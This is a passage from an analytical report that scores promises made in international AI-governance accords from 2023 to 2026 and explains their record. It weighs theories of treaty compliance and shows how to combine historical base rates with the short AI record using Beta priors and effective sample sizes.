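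The New York meeting also has a harder task than the one in Geneva, which governments could attend without agreeing on any text. The New York co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Some governments will have to negotiate, and the United States and China start with very different positions.

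### Scores

The scores below are as of December 2026. Four of the five "delivered" scores come from carrying out one decision, resolution 79/325, so they should not count as independent successes in a success rate. The global fund has no row because no government has promised to pay into it.

| Promise | Who made it | Deadline or scoring date | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop safeguards and spread the benefits of AI | All UN members | None given; scored now | Unlabelled | Not observable |
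| Help developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure | All UN members | None given; scored now | Unlabelled | Not observable |
| Submit options for financing AI capacity-building | UN Secretary-General, at the Assembly's request | September 2025 | Output | Delivered |
| Create the panel and appoint 40 members | UN General Assembly | None given; scored at the appointments | Output | Delivered |
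| Present an annual report at the dialogue | UN Scientific Panel | July 2026 | Output | Delivered |
| Hold the first dialogue in Geneva | UN General Assembly | 2026 | Output | Delivered |
| Draft a summary of the first dialogue | Co-chairs | None given; scored at publication | Output | Delivered |
| Hold the second dialogue in New York | UN General Assembly | 2027 | Output | Not yet due |
| Agree common understandings on priority areas | Co-chairs and governments | Before the Compact's review | Output | Not yet due |
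| Establish WAICO | 29 countries; outside the thirteen accords | None given; to be scored in July 2027 | Output | Not yet due |

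## Why the accords produced reports and institutions but few limits on behaviour

The UN's AI resolutions led to a panel, a report and a meeting, but its appeals to governments produced nothing an outsider could score. The other accords follow much the same pattern. The table below totals the scores for all thirteen accords. It leaves out the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is not one of them, and counts the network of safety institutes once, at its score under the Seoul wording.

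| Type of promise | Delivered | Partly delivered | Not delivered | Not observable | Not yet due | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and other documents | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Bodies and testing capacity | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Meetings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reporting and information-sharing schemes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| **All outputs** | 13 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 29 |
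| **Behavioural constraints** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Unlabelled** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **All promises** | 13 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 39 |

Twenty of the 29 outputs were due and open to checking. Governments, companies and UN bodies delivered 13 of these in full (65 percent) and six in part, and failed to deliver one, the proposals for risk thresholds. No outsider can yet tell whether anyone kept the four behavioural constraints, because each is either impossible to check from outside or not yet in force. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that promises to limit behaviour fail more often than promises to write reports. The visible difference is that governments and companies were willing to promise about seven times as many outputs as constraints.

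Recoding the doubtful outputs changes the success rate but not this gap. A strict coder could rate the interim scientific report, the UN panel's preliminary report, the network of institutes and the US–China talks held during trade consultations as only "partly delivered". That would leave nine of 20 outputs delivered in full, or 45 percent. A coder who treated the thresholds promise as only an ambition and excluded it would get 13 of 19, or 68 percent. One row was certain to score "delivered" because it covers only the three signatories of the Council of Europe convention that have already declared how they will treat companies. Without that row, the rate is 12 of 19, or 63 percent.

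One of the constraints is the Seoul companies' promise to withhold models whose risks exceed their thresholds. "Not observable" still seems the right score for their conduct, though changes in their policies point towards failure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. A coder who went by published policy could change the score to "not delivered". But a company can weaken a pause clause without ever releasing a model that the old clause would have stopped, and the reviewers were grading for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for aggressive action on AI risk.

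### Did governments promise only what they already planned?

Political scientists argued over a similar pattern in the 1990s, when several scholars reported that states generally comply with treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

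Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore want to compare treaties by "depth", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

In their worked example, two countries each have tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by keeping its tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so only the threat of a longer trade war would deter cheating. A 5 percent cut needs the threat of two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

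None of the thirteen AI accords provides a penalty for breach. If Downs and colleagues are right, most of the promises should require little beyond what the signatories would have done anyway, and the few that demand more should fail. Much of the record fits the first prediction. Britain already had a taskforce that became its safety institute, neither the United States nor China was going to let software launch nuclear weapons, and the EU ratified the convention based on laws it had already passed. The Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models was potentially the most demanding, and it is the one that companies have since weakened.

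The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s is an older parallel. Downs and colleagues cite it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. It let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000.

The thresholds promise fits less well with the idea that governments sign only what they already mean to do, because 27 countries and the EU promised proposals that never appeared. Up to seven companies also published their first safety framework after promising one at Seoul, which suggests that the promise had some effect.

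The selection argument is also hard to refute, because anyone can answer a counterexample by revising the guess about what states would have done anyway. For example, Downs and colleagues concede that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on deep cuts to missiles without strong enforcement, but suspect, perhaps correctly, that the Soviet collapse made those cuts less of a sacrifice than they looked.

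International agreements in other fields often lack enforcement too. Guzman, a scholar of international law, notes that states routinely leave monitoring and compulsory dispute settlement out of their agreements, although both would make compliance more likely.

### One host or many signatories

A second explanation is that one willing host can produce a report or hold a conference, while limiting behaviour requires many states to act. The 20 outputs that were due and observable allow a partial test of this, because some depended on a single government or organisation and others on several.

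| Who had to act | Delivered | Partly delivered | Not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government or organisation | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Several governments or companies | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Britain, the OECD and UN bodies delivered in full on all nine promises that one of them could carry out alone. When several governments or companies each had to act, they delivered in full on four promises out of eleven. Under the strict recoding, the figures are seven of nine and two of eleven, so the gap remains. It deserves some caution because four of the nine successes come from one UN resolution, and anyone who groups the promises after seeing the scores can find a grouping that produces a gap.

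A secretariat with a chair and a deadline can easily write a report, but getting one from every member is harder, as the OECD found with the companies in the Hiroshima scheme. Older treaties offer some support for this. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, report that four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report yearly consumption of the banned chemicals.

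The number of actors is a much weaker explanation for why there are so few constraints. A government can keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons without waiting for anyone else, and a company can withhold its own model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found a similar imbalance within individual countries. The report, many of whose contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI, or for reporting incidents and near misses, although a parliament can legislate on either without a summit.

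Vague wording explains a different part of the table. Nobody can score a promise that is too vague to breach, and five of the six unlabelled promises are rated "not observable". The thresholds promise was specific, so its failure is easy to see. Vagueness is not the main obstacle to checking the constraints, however. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is clear enough, but outsiders can't check it because launch procedures are secret.

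Chayes and Chayes point out that negotiators often choose general language because there is no political agreement on anything more precise. In that case, removing the vague wording would not produce a limit, and the governments would probably have signed nothing.

### Companies, elections and rivalry

Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government that promises to limit it is making a promise about those companies' conduct. Chayes and Chayes distinguish older treaties that govern a state's own conduct from those that require it to regulate private conduct. A state can keep a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but to cut sulphur dioxide it must pass a law, write regulations and make power stations obey them.

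If this is the main difficulty, companies should have a worse record than governments, and they do. Companies fully delivered none of the three outputs they owed that outsiders could check, while governments and UN bodies delivered 13 of 17. However, the comparison is confounded because each company promise required at least thirteen companies to comply, so if one fell short, the promise did not count as fully delivered.

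Some companies keep their promises better than others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept their promises to the American government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent. All sixteen made their promises to the same government, so neither diplomacy nor a change of president can explain the difference.

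Governments do have some power over developers, however. Tanner and colleagues mention a hold that the American government placed on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026. Even an administration that prefers voluntary schemes was able to restrain a leading developer when it wanted to. Company control therefore explains why governments made so many requests of companies, but not why they rarely turned those requests into orders.

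One possible explanation is the change of government in Washington. An executive order of January 2025 revoked the federal safety requirements that Biden had established (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). The United States then declined to support the Paris statement, the second full scientific report and the membership of the UN panel. Three of the four constraints also date from before Trump took office, and the fourth is the doubtful understanding from Shenzhen.

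Trump's election explains several missing signatures, but constraints were scarce before it. The Bletchley text, agreed while Biden was president, contains none, and Biden was still in office for eight of the nine months that governments had to propose risk thresholds. The retreat also went well beyond the United States. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a general turn towards growth and competitiveness, and lists the EU's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive among the signs. The European Commission had the same president throughout.

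Rivalry between states does not by itself explain why the accords set so few limits. If it did, allies should find limits easier to agree on than rivals do. But the G7 governments accepted no constraint on themselves in the Hiroshima code, while two of the four constraints in the table are between the United States and China.

A narrower version of this explanation fits the evidence better. Rivals can agree to avoid something that neither wants, such as an accidental nuclear war, but not to give up an advantage. That fits the Lima statement and Washington's decision to leave chip export controls out of the proposed alert system. It is also very close to the selection argument. Competition between companies may matter more, since a developer that pauses alone could lose customers to one that doesn't. The weakened pause commitments are consistent with that but don't prove it.

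### Is it too early to tell?

Downs and colleagues were responding partly to Chayes and Chayes, whose view is much more favourable to the accords. Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their agreements, because officials follow established rules by habit and because negotiating a treaty changes what a government thinks its interests are. They admit that nobody can prove this assumption or its opposite. When states do fall short, they usually blame ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that social and economic change takes. They would therefore clarify the duty and help the state meet it, and would seldom punish it.

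The failure over risk thresholds looks like this kind of problem. The ministers lacked an agreed method and put nobody in charge, and there is no public sign that any government blocked the work to gain an advantage. A secretariat might have prevented the failure. The weakened pause clauses look more like the problem Downs and colleagues described, because leading developers had the expertise to keep their own rules but chose to change them.

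Chayes and Chayes also give examples of agreements that began with almost no duties and added more later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required its members to halve their consumption of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them by that date. In Europe, governments signed a general agreement on air pollution in 1979 and set limits on sulphur six years later. The Bletchley Declaration is three years old, a year past the point at which the ozone agreement led to limits and halfway to the point at which the air pollution agreement did.

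Downs and colleagues read the ozone case differently, noting that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. The tougher text may therefore have recorded a change already under way. By their reasoning, a tough AI treaty would follow once the leading developers had little left to lose from it.

The Council of Europe convention is not yet in force, so it is reasonable to argue that it needs more time. That argument is weaker for the summits. The ozone agreements kept to one subject and became stricter, whereas the summits after Bletchley took on more subjects and members and became vaguer. If limits were only slow to develop, the Seoul promise to pause should also have been firmer after two years than at the start, but at four of the largest developers it was weaker.

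Soft law can still be useful. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines hard law as precise, binding duties that a third party has the authority to interpret or apply. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Governments often prefer it because it is easier to agree on and leaves room to adjust when they are unsure what they are dealing with, as they are with advanced AI. Soft law sometimes develops into hard law. Hardly any of the AI accords have done so, though some of their language has become binding through domestic legislation.

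### How accord language reached domestic law

The clearest case is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to a framework with measurable risk tiers. They may proceed with a model only if they determine its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess it, and if necessary keep it off the market or withdraw it. Companies made nearly the same promise at Seoul.

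The code also makes the promise easier to check. A signatory must submit its framework to the EU's AI Office and, before releasing a model, explain why the risks are acceptable. Whenever it revises the framework, it must record what changed and why. The company still chooses its own risk tiers, and the public won't see everything, but a regulator with the power to fine can question the company, which the Seoul text did not provide for.

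The AI Act already required companies to manage systemic risks, so the Seoul commitments can have influenced only how they do it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) found the core elements of company safety frameworks in both the Seoul commitments and a draft of the EU's code of practice. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, writes that the code builds on the Hiroshima and Seoul texts, among others, and gives legal weight to existing norms. Prović works at the AI Office, and so is well placed to know but has some reason to present the code as uncontroversial. The code also has a small but direct link to an institution that the summits produced, because it lets the AI Office endorse the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a source of information about risks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report promised at Bletchley, also chaired one of the working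 groups behind the code's safety chapter.

The drafters could have copied most of the rest from the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul. The accords probably helped the drafters by making the idea look like an international norm rather than those companies' own practice, but how much they helped is unknown.

The code's list of signatories offers a small test of whether law works better than a summit pledge. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists nine of the sixteen original Seoul companies as signatories of the safety chapter. They include Mistral AI, which had published no framework by the Seoul deadline, and IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices. Meta published a framework for Seoul but has not signed the code. Signing requires little of a company that has no model powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter, and IBM may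 be such a company. A signature is also poor evidence of good practice, since Mistral got a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers a year after the code appeared.

American states have taken the same approach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks and, since January 2026, has made large developers report the most dangerous incidents within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to implement their frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Tanner and colleagues record a discussion in which the California reporting rules were said to draw partly on the International AI Safety Report, and this is better evidence of the report's influence than a minister's praise.

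Participants in the same discussion thought that the report's risk categories had also entered Chinese AI law. This claim is harder to accept without a text to compare, because China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and not law, uses different categories.

Only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary risk management into requirements, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Hard law can also be softened, as in 2026, when the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, though not its rules for general-purpose models. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argue that hard and soft law can work against each other as well as complement each other. A government that dislikes regulation can point to a voluntary scheme as a reason not to legislate.

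So far, even binding rules have produced documents faster than limits on behaviour. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Four of the five companies were among those whose pause commitments the reviewers judged weaker. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers for only a few months, so it is too soon to know whether enforcement will change this.

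### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The number of actors that had to act is the best supported explanation for why some outputs succeeded and others did not. It is much less useful for explaining why there were so few limits on behaviour. Selection seems the strongest candidate there, because it accounts for both the limits that required little and the demanding one that companies have begun to abandon. Elections and rivalry between states seem secondary. Company control can't be ruled out, because nearly every company promise also needed many companies to act, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

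The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are selection, meaning that signatories promised what they already planned to do, and ease, meaning that they kept the promises that were easy to keep. Almost everything that one government or organisation could deliver alone was easy, and often already planned, so both explanations predict the same successes. A difficult promise that a single government could keep would help distinguish them. Suppose Britain promised at a summit to give its AI Security Institute the legal power to demand access to models before release. Parliament could do that without any other country's consent, but ministers would have to overcome opposition from the companies. If they had no bill in preparation when they made the promise and passed one anyway, that would be a counterexample to the selection argument. Nothing in the record from 2023 to 2026 comes close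 to such a case.

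## Which historical success rates a forecaster can borrow

Published success rates for older agreements range from about a third to more than 99 percent. The researchers disagree less than that range suggests, because they counted different things.

### Supporting action: 78 percent

The most convenient success rate to borrow is the G7 Research Group's long-run average, which Scott puts at 78 percent for promises on all subjects. It is so high partly because the group's scoring rules are lenient.

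Compliance has also risen over time, which the long-run average doesn't show. On trade, G7 members' compliance averaged 52 percent for the summits of 1975 to 2003 and 78 percent for those of 2004 to 2024, according to *G7 France: The Évian Summit*. Across all subjects, the final scores van Nieuwstadt and Goheen list for the five summits from 2021 to 2025 average 90 percent. Governments may have become more reliable or started promising less. In *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, Kirton (2026) classed 14 of the 15 promises from the first summit in 1975 as ambitious, but only 65 of the 128 from 1996.

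The success rate depends even more on what counts as one case than on the period. Of the 160 scores for the 2025 summit, 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for failure.

| Way of counting the 2025 scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score, with half credit for partial compliance | 80% |
| Share of the 160 scores that show full compliance | 66% |
| Share of the 20 promises that all eight members kept in full | 20% |

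All three figures are correct. People quote the first, but the third is closest to what a forecaster needs when an AI accord requires every signatory to act. Multiplying the members' individual compliance rates underestimates how often they all comply, because a promise that is easy for one rich democracy is usually easy for the others. If each member had an independent 66 percent chance of complying, all eight would comply about 4 percent of the time, but the real share was five times higher.

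### Change achieved: 32 percent

A much lower figure comes from von Furstenberg and Daniels, in *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* They took 209 promises from the first 15 G7 summits, held between 1975 and 1989, that were specific enough to measure. Most concerned the economy. They scored each one by a simple ratio, with limits of 1 and −1:

score = change achieved / change promised

A government that promised to raise growth from 3 to 5 percent would score 0.5 if growth reached 4 percent, and −0.5 if it fell to 2 percent. The average score was 0.317, so the leaders delivered a little under a third of the change they had promised.

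That average is not the chance that a government keeps a promise. Governments would score about 0.32 if they delivered a third of every promise, or if they fully kept 66 of every 100 promises and did the exact opposite on the other 34. Scores also vary widely between summits, from 0.86 in 1987 to −0.45 in 1988, so one summit's score is a poor guide to the next.

The ten promises about direct policy measures, mostly taxes and spending, averaged only 0.28. That is a small sample, but it suggests that the low scores weren't due only to governments' limited control over the economy, including inflation, the subject of 84 of the 209 promises. Von Furstenberg and Daniels decline to say how much of the change came from the summits and how much the leaders had already expected. If some of it would have happened anyway, 0.32 overstates what the promises achieved.

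### Intended effect: no usable percentage

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises their 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the largest review of whether treaties work. The study gathered 224 quantitative evaluations and pooled the 82 of higher quality, but it does not give a success rate. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. The study found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

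A field can show no overall effect even though some of its treaties worked, so one successful field out of six does not imply a 17 percent success rate for treaties. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have worked but lack good studies showing it. They put the findings on a common statistical scale rather than sorting treaties into successes and failures.

The review is more useful for deciding whether to adjust a rate up or down. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results, while oversight, complaint procedures and transparency were not. The AI accords rely heavily on transparency and contain no penalties, so a forecaster should start with a low probability that they will change behaviour. There is also suggestive evidence that larger negotiations tended to produce weaker effects, which would be a reason to go lower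 still for texts with 90 signatories.

### Non-binding texts and arms control

Most AI accords are non-binding, so the reference class would ideally be other non-binding texts. *Commitment and Compliance* (Shelton, 2000) is the best-known collection on these and came out of a three-year project by the American Society of International Law. It covers human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance. The project's leaders expected compliance to depend on the institutions around a text, regional differences, the type of obligation, and how specific the wording was.

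Case studies like these show a forecaster what to look for, but not how often commitments succeed. Governments also adopt non-binding texts for different reasons. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Commitment and Compliance* (1999) lists reaffirming existing norms as one of them. A text that does only this can hardly fail, so pooling it with texts meant to change what governments do would give a success rate that isn't accurate for either kind.

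The World Health Organization's non-binding code on recruiting health workers resembles an AI constraint fairly closely. It discourages rich countries from hiring doctors and nurses away from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports the views of informed people in four high-income countries eleven months and four years after the code's adoption. Both times, most said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. This evidence is opinion about a single code, but the people asked had little obvious reason to play down its effect.

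For military AI, the natural comparison is arms control. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states do. They call arms control "the exception rather than the rule", but they are comparing it with all the cases in which states compete without limits, so this is not a failure rate for signed agreements. Their examples of success include the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. They think success is more likely when the limit is clear, states can check on each other, and only a few countries need to agree.

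### Formal exit: under 1 percent

States rarely leave treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and only 572 cases, equal to 0.8 percent of ratifications, in which a state left on its own while others stayed.

The exit rate is higher under a broader definition that includes routine exits, such as when a state joins a revised treaty and automatically leaves the old one. Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties registered with the UN 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, or 4.8 exits per 100 ratifications. At least one state had left 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded since 1945, or 3.5 percent. The share was 14 percent for treaties from 1945 to 1949, which states had had the longest to leave, so the chance of an exit within five years must be lower than these percentages.

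A government can ignore its duties under a treaty without leaving it, so staying in doesn't show that it complies. Leaving can also hurt the government that leaves. Schmidt finds that a treaty's other members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years.

These exit rates don't apply to declarations, because a state can stop following one without formally leaving it. Schmidt excludes informal agreements because outsiders can't observe when a state enters or exits them. The United States never withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration, but it declined to support some of what followed. The declaration's lack of formal exits therefore doesn't show whether its signatories followed through.

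### The matching rule

A forecaster should borrow a rate only for a question about the same kind of success. A rate for action taken can be a starting point for forecasting outputs, but not behavioural constraints. A withdrawal rate can be a starting point for forecasting whether a country will remain in a treaty, but is almost no help in forecasting whether a declaration will still matter. The rate and the question must also use the same unit, as the three ways of counting the 2025 scores show.

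| Source | What was counted | Sample | Result | What it can stand in for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | Supporting action, with half credit | Selected G7 promises since 1975 | 78% | Outputs, after allowing for a stricter test |
| van Nieuwstadt and Goheen | Full compliance by one member | 160 scores for 2025 | 66% | An output that one government owes |
| von Furstenberg and Daniels | Share of the promised change achieved | 209 G7 promises, 1975–89 | 32% | Progress towards a numerical target |
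| Poirier and Hoffman | Intended effect | 224 evaluations of treaties | No rate | A reason to start low on constraints |
| Shelton | Compliance with non-binding norms | Case studies in four fields | No rate | A list of things to look for |
| Schmidt | Formal exit by one state | 74,255 ratifications, 1945–2010 | 0.8% | Whether a country stays in a treaty |

### One accord, two chances of success

Suppose ten governments promise at a summit to raise the number of public employees who test AI models from 1,000 to 2,000 within a year. Two forecasters, Clara and Dan, estimate the accord's chance of success. Clara borrows the G7 Research Group's 78 percent, while Dan borrows the 32 percent from von Furstenberg and Daniels.

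A year later, every government has funded new posts, opened a training course, and signed agreements with universities. There are now 1,320 testers. All ten governments would probably get full marks under the Toronto rules, and Clara feels vindicated. Dan's measure gives them a score of 0.32, which matches the historical average, because they added 320 of the promised 1,000 extra testers.

Clara and Dan gave the same accord different chances of success, one high and one low, because they defined success differently. They didn't disagree about what would happen. Neither figure was an estimate of the chance that there would be 2,000 testers by the deadline, and the answer to that question would be no.

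Converting one figure to the other's scale makes things worse. Both scales run from −1 to +1, so Clara might put Dan's 0.317 through the Toronto formula:

(0.317 + 1) / 2 = 0.66, or 66 percent

Although Clara's conversion seems to remove most of the gap, it would give 50 percent to governments that hired no testers at all. A zero means partial compliance on the Toronto scale, but on the other scale it means that nothing changed.

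### Three starting rates

The rates below are for promises in a new AI accord. A forecaster could be about 80 percent confident that the true long-run frequency lies within the plausible range.

| Outcome | Test | Starting rate | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output delivered | The promised report, body, meeting or scheme exists, in full and on time | 60% | 40–80% | G7 scores, adjusted by judgement |
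| Constraint adopted | The accord promises a limit, and within two years the parties have put a published rule into force that is new to them | 15% | 5–35% | Judgement, guided by the studies of effect |
| Accord still active after five years | In the fifth year, its parties or staff still meet, report or publish under it | 55% | 30–80% | Judgement alone |

These rates exclude the results of the thirteen AI accords, because a forecaster who included them in the starting rate and then updated on them would count them twice. The separation can't be perfect, since anyone choosing the rates in late 2026 already knows the results of many of the accords, which is another reason for wide ranges.

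The output rate has the best support. Individual G7 members complied fully in 66 percent of cases for 2025 and 91 percent for 2023, but all eight did so on only a fifth of the 2025 promises. AI outputs also face a stricter test than supporting action. Sixty percent is a compromise, and another forecaster could defend 50 or 70. A rate near 70 is more sensible when one organisation can deliver the output alone, and a rate near 50 when many governments each have to act.

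For constraints, the 32 percent figure from von Furstenberg and Daniels is a rough upper guide, because it includes change that would have happened anyway. The treaty review and the WHO code support a lower rate. A rule must be new to count, because governments tend to promise limits they already meet. The 15 percent estimate applies only to accords that promise a limit. Most don't, so a randomly chosen accord is even less likely to lead to a new limit.

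No study here counted how long declarations stay active, so the third rate is only an informed guess. One willing host can keep meetings going for years, and governments rarely end anything formally. But leaders lose interest, and Scharre and Lamberth note that some arms agreements hold only until technology or politics changes. AI is changing faster than most of the technologies they studied. A rate slightly above 50 percent seems reasonable for a declaration staying active. If the question is only whether a treaty will still be legally in force, the exit figures apply, and a forecaster could start above 95 percent.

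## Updating a historical rate on a short record

Older agreements suggest a starting rate of 60 percent for outputs. By December 2026, governments, companies and UN bodies had delivered 13 of the 20 AI outputs that were due and could be checked, or 65 percent. Combining the two rates takes only simple arithmetic, but it is harder to decide how many of the 20 cases are independent and how much weight to give the older agreements.

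### Adding new cases to an old rate

In the homeowner's city, 40 percent of kitchens are finished on time, while her builder has finished three out of three on time. She can combine the two rates by treating the city's record as a small number of imaginary kitchens. If she gives that record a weight of 10, she acts as if she had already seen this builder finish four kitchens on time and six late. Adding the three real ones makes seven on time out of 13, so she estimates a 54 percent chance that the next kitchen will be on time.

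A prior is the probability, with its weight, that a forecaster holds before counting the new cases. Statisticians write the homeowner's prior as Beta(4, 6), for four imaginary successes and six imaginary failures. A prior with mean m and weight w is Beta(a, b), where:

a = m × w

b = (1 − m) × w

After s successes in n new cases, the estimate becomes:

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

The weight matters a great deal when there are few new cases. With a weight of 2, the homeowner's estimate would be 76 percent. With a weight of 400, the number of kitchens behind the city's rate, it would stay at 40 percent, almost unaffected by the builder's own record. The weight should depend on how well other builders' kitchens predict this builder's work, and even 400 of them may not predict it well.

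The formula works the same way for bad news. Suppose a forecaster starts with Beta(5, 5), a 50 percent chance with a weight of 10, and then sees one success in eight cases:

(5 + 1) / (10 + 8) = 0.33

The new cases alone would give a rate of 12.5 percent. They make up eight of the 18 cases in the sum, so the estimate moves eight eighteenths of the way from the historical rate to 12.5 percent.

A Beta prior also describes how unsure the forecaster is, so its weight can be chosen to match that uncertainty. For outputs, a forecaster could be about 80 percent confident that the rate lies within the plausible range of 40 to 80 percent. Beta(6, 4) has a mean of 60 percent and puts a little over 80 percent of its probability in that range. For constraints, the starting rate was 15 percent and the plausible range was 5 to 35 percent. Beta(1.5, 8.5) puts 77 percent of its probability in that range,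 which is close enough. Both priors have a weight of 10.

### Outputs and constraints need separate counts

For outputs, only full delivery counts as a success, because the starting rate was for promises kept in full and on time. If all 20 cases were independent, the new estimate would be (6 + 13) / (10 + 20), or 63 percent.

The scoring grid yields no count for constraints because outsiders can't see whether anyone kept them. But the 15 percent starting rate is for an outcome they can see, a published rule that is new to the parties and in force within two years. Two of the four constraints are now two years old, and neither meets that standard. Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons fails because American policy already required more and China has published no matching rule for its own forces. The Seoul companies' promise to withhold dangerous models fails because eight of the twenty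 signatories still had no safety framework in December 2025, five months before the two years were up.

The estimate for constraints falls from 15 to 12.5 percent because neither of the two finished cases succeeded. The other two constraints are unfinished. The Shenzhen understanding is less than a month old, and the duties in the Council of Europe convention begin only when it enters into force.

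Combining both types would give 13 successes in 22 cases, or 59 percent. That rate would be far too high as a forecast for a promised limit on military AI.

### How many independent cases are there?

The formula assumes that each new case is independent of the others, but AI accords aren't. Velasco and colleagues note that the Seoul summit brought together the same participants as Bletchley, in the same format. A political change can also affect many accords at once. RUSI's commentary describes the Paris summit as adapting to "post-election political realities", and the American election it refers to also affected the scientific report and the UN panel.

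Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they survey patients from a few doctors' practices. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients in a practice are identical and measuring a second one adds nothing. A survey of 200 such patients from ten practices would be worth ten cases. This is the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that a set of related cases is worth. For clusters of k cases each:

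effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The correlation r measures how alike the cases within a cluster are. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 each cluster counts as a single case. Eight cases in clusters of four, with r at 0.5, are worth 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 cases. The successes shrink in the same proportion, so one success becomes 0.4. The forecaster who started with Beta(5, 5) should therefore have calculated:

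(5 + 0.4) / (10 + 3.2) = 0.41

Ignoring the dependence made the bad news look worse than it was, and gave 0.33.

The 20 AI outputs fall into five families. Eleven come from Bletchley and Seoul, five from the UN, two from the Hiroshima process, and one each from the US–China talks and the Council of Europe. The average family has four members, so with r at 0.5 the 20 outputs count as eight independent cases, of which 5.2 are successes. The estimate becomes (6 + 5.2) / (10 + 8), or 62 percent.

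The families differ so much in size that the average is a poor measure of cluster size. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends the average when clusters are similar in size, and describes using the largest cluster as the conservative choice. With k set to 11, the size of the largest family, the 20 outputs count as only 3.3 cases, and the estimate is 61 percent.

The estimate barely changes because the AI record happens to be close to the starting rate. The correction affects confidence more. Twenty independent cases would narrow the plausible range from 40–80 percent to about 52–74 percent. If the outputs count as only eight independent cases, they narrow it only to about 47–77 percent, so the forecaster has learned rather little from three years of accords.

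An r of 0.5 is a guess, because five families are too few to measure r from the record. It is high by the standards of other fields. Most published correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to the same education paper, although the range is wide. A higher value may suit accords because they often share several heads of government. With r at 0.2, the outputs would count as 12.5 cases and the estimate would be 63 percent.

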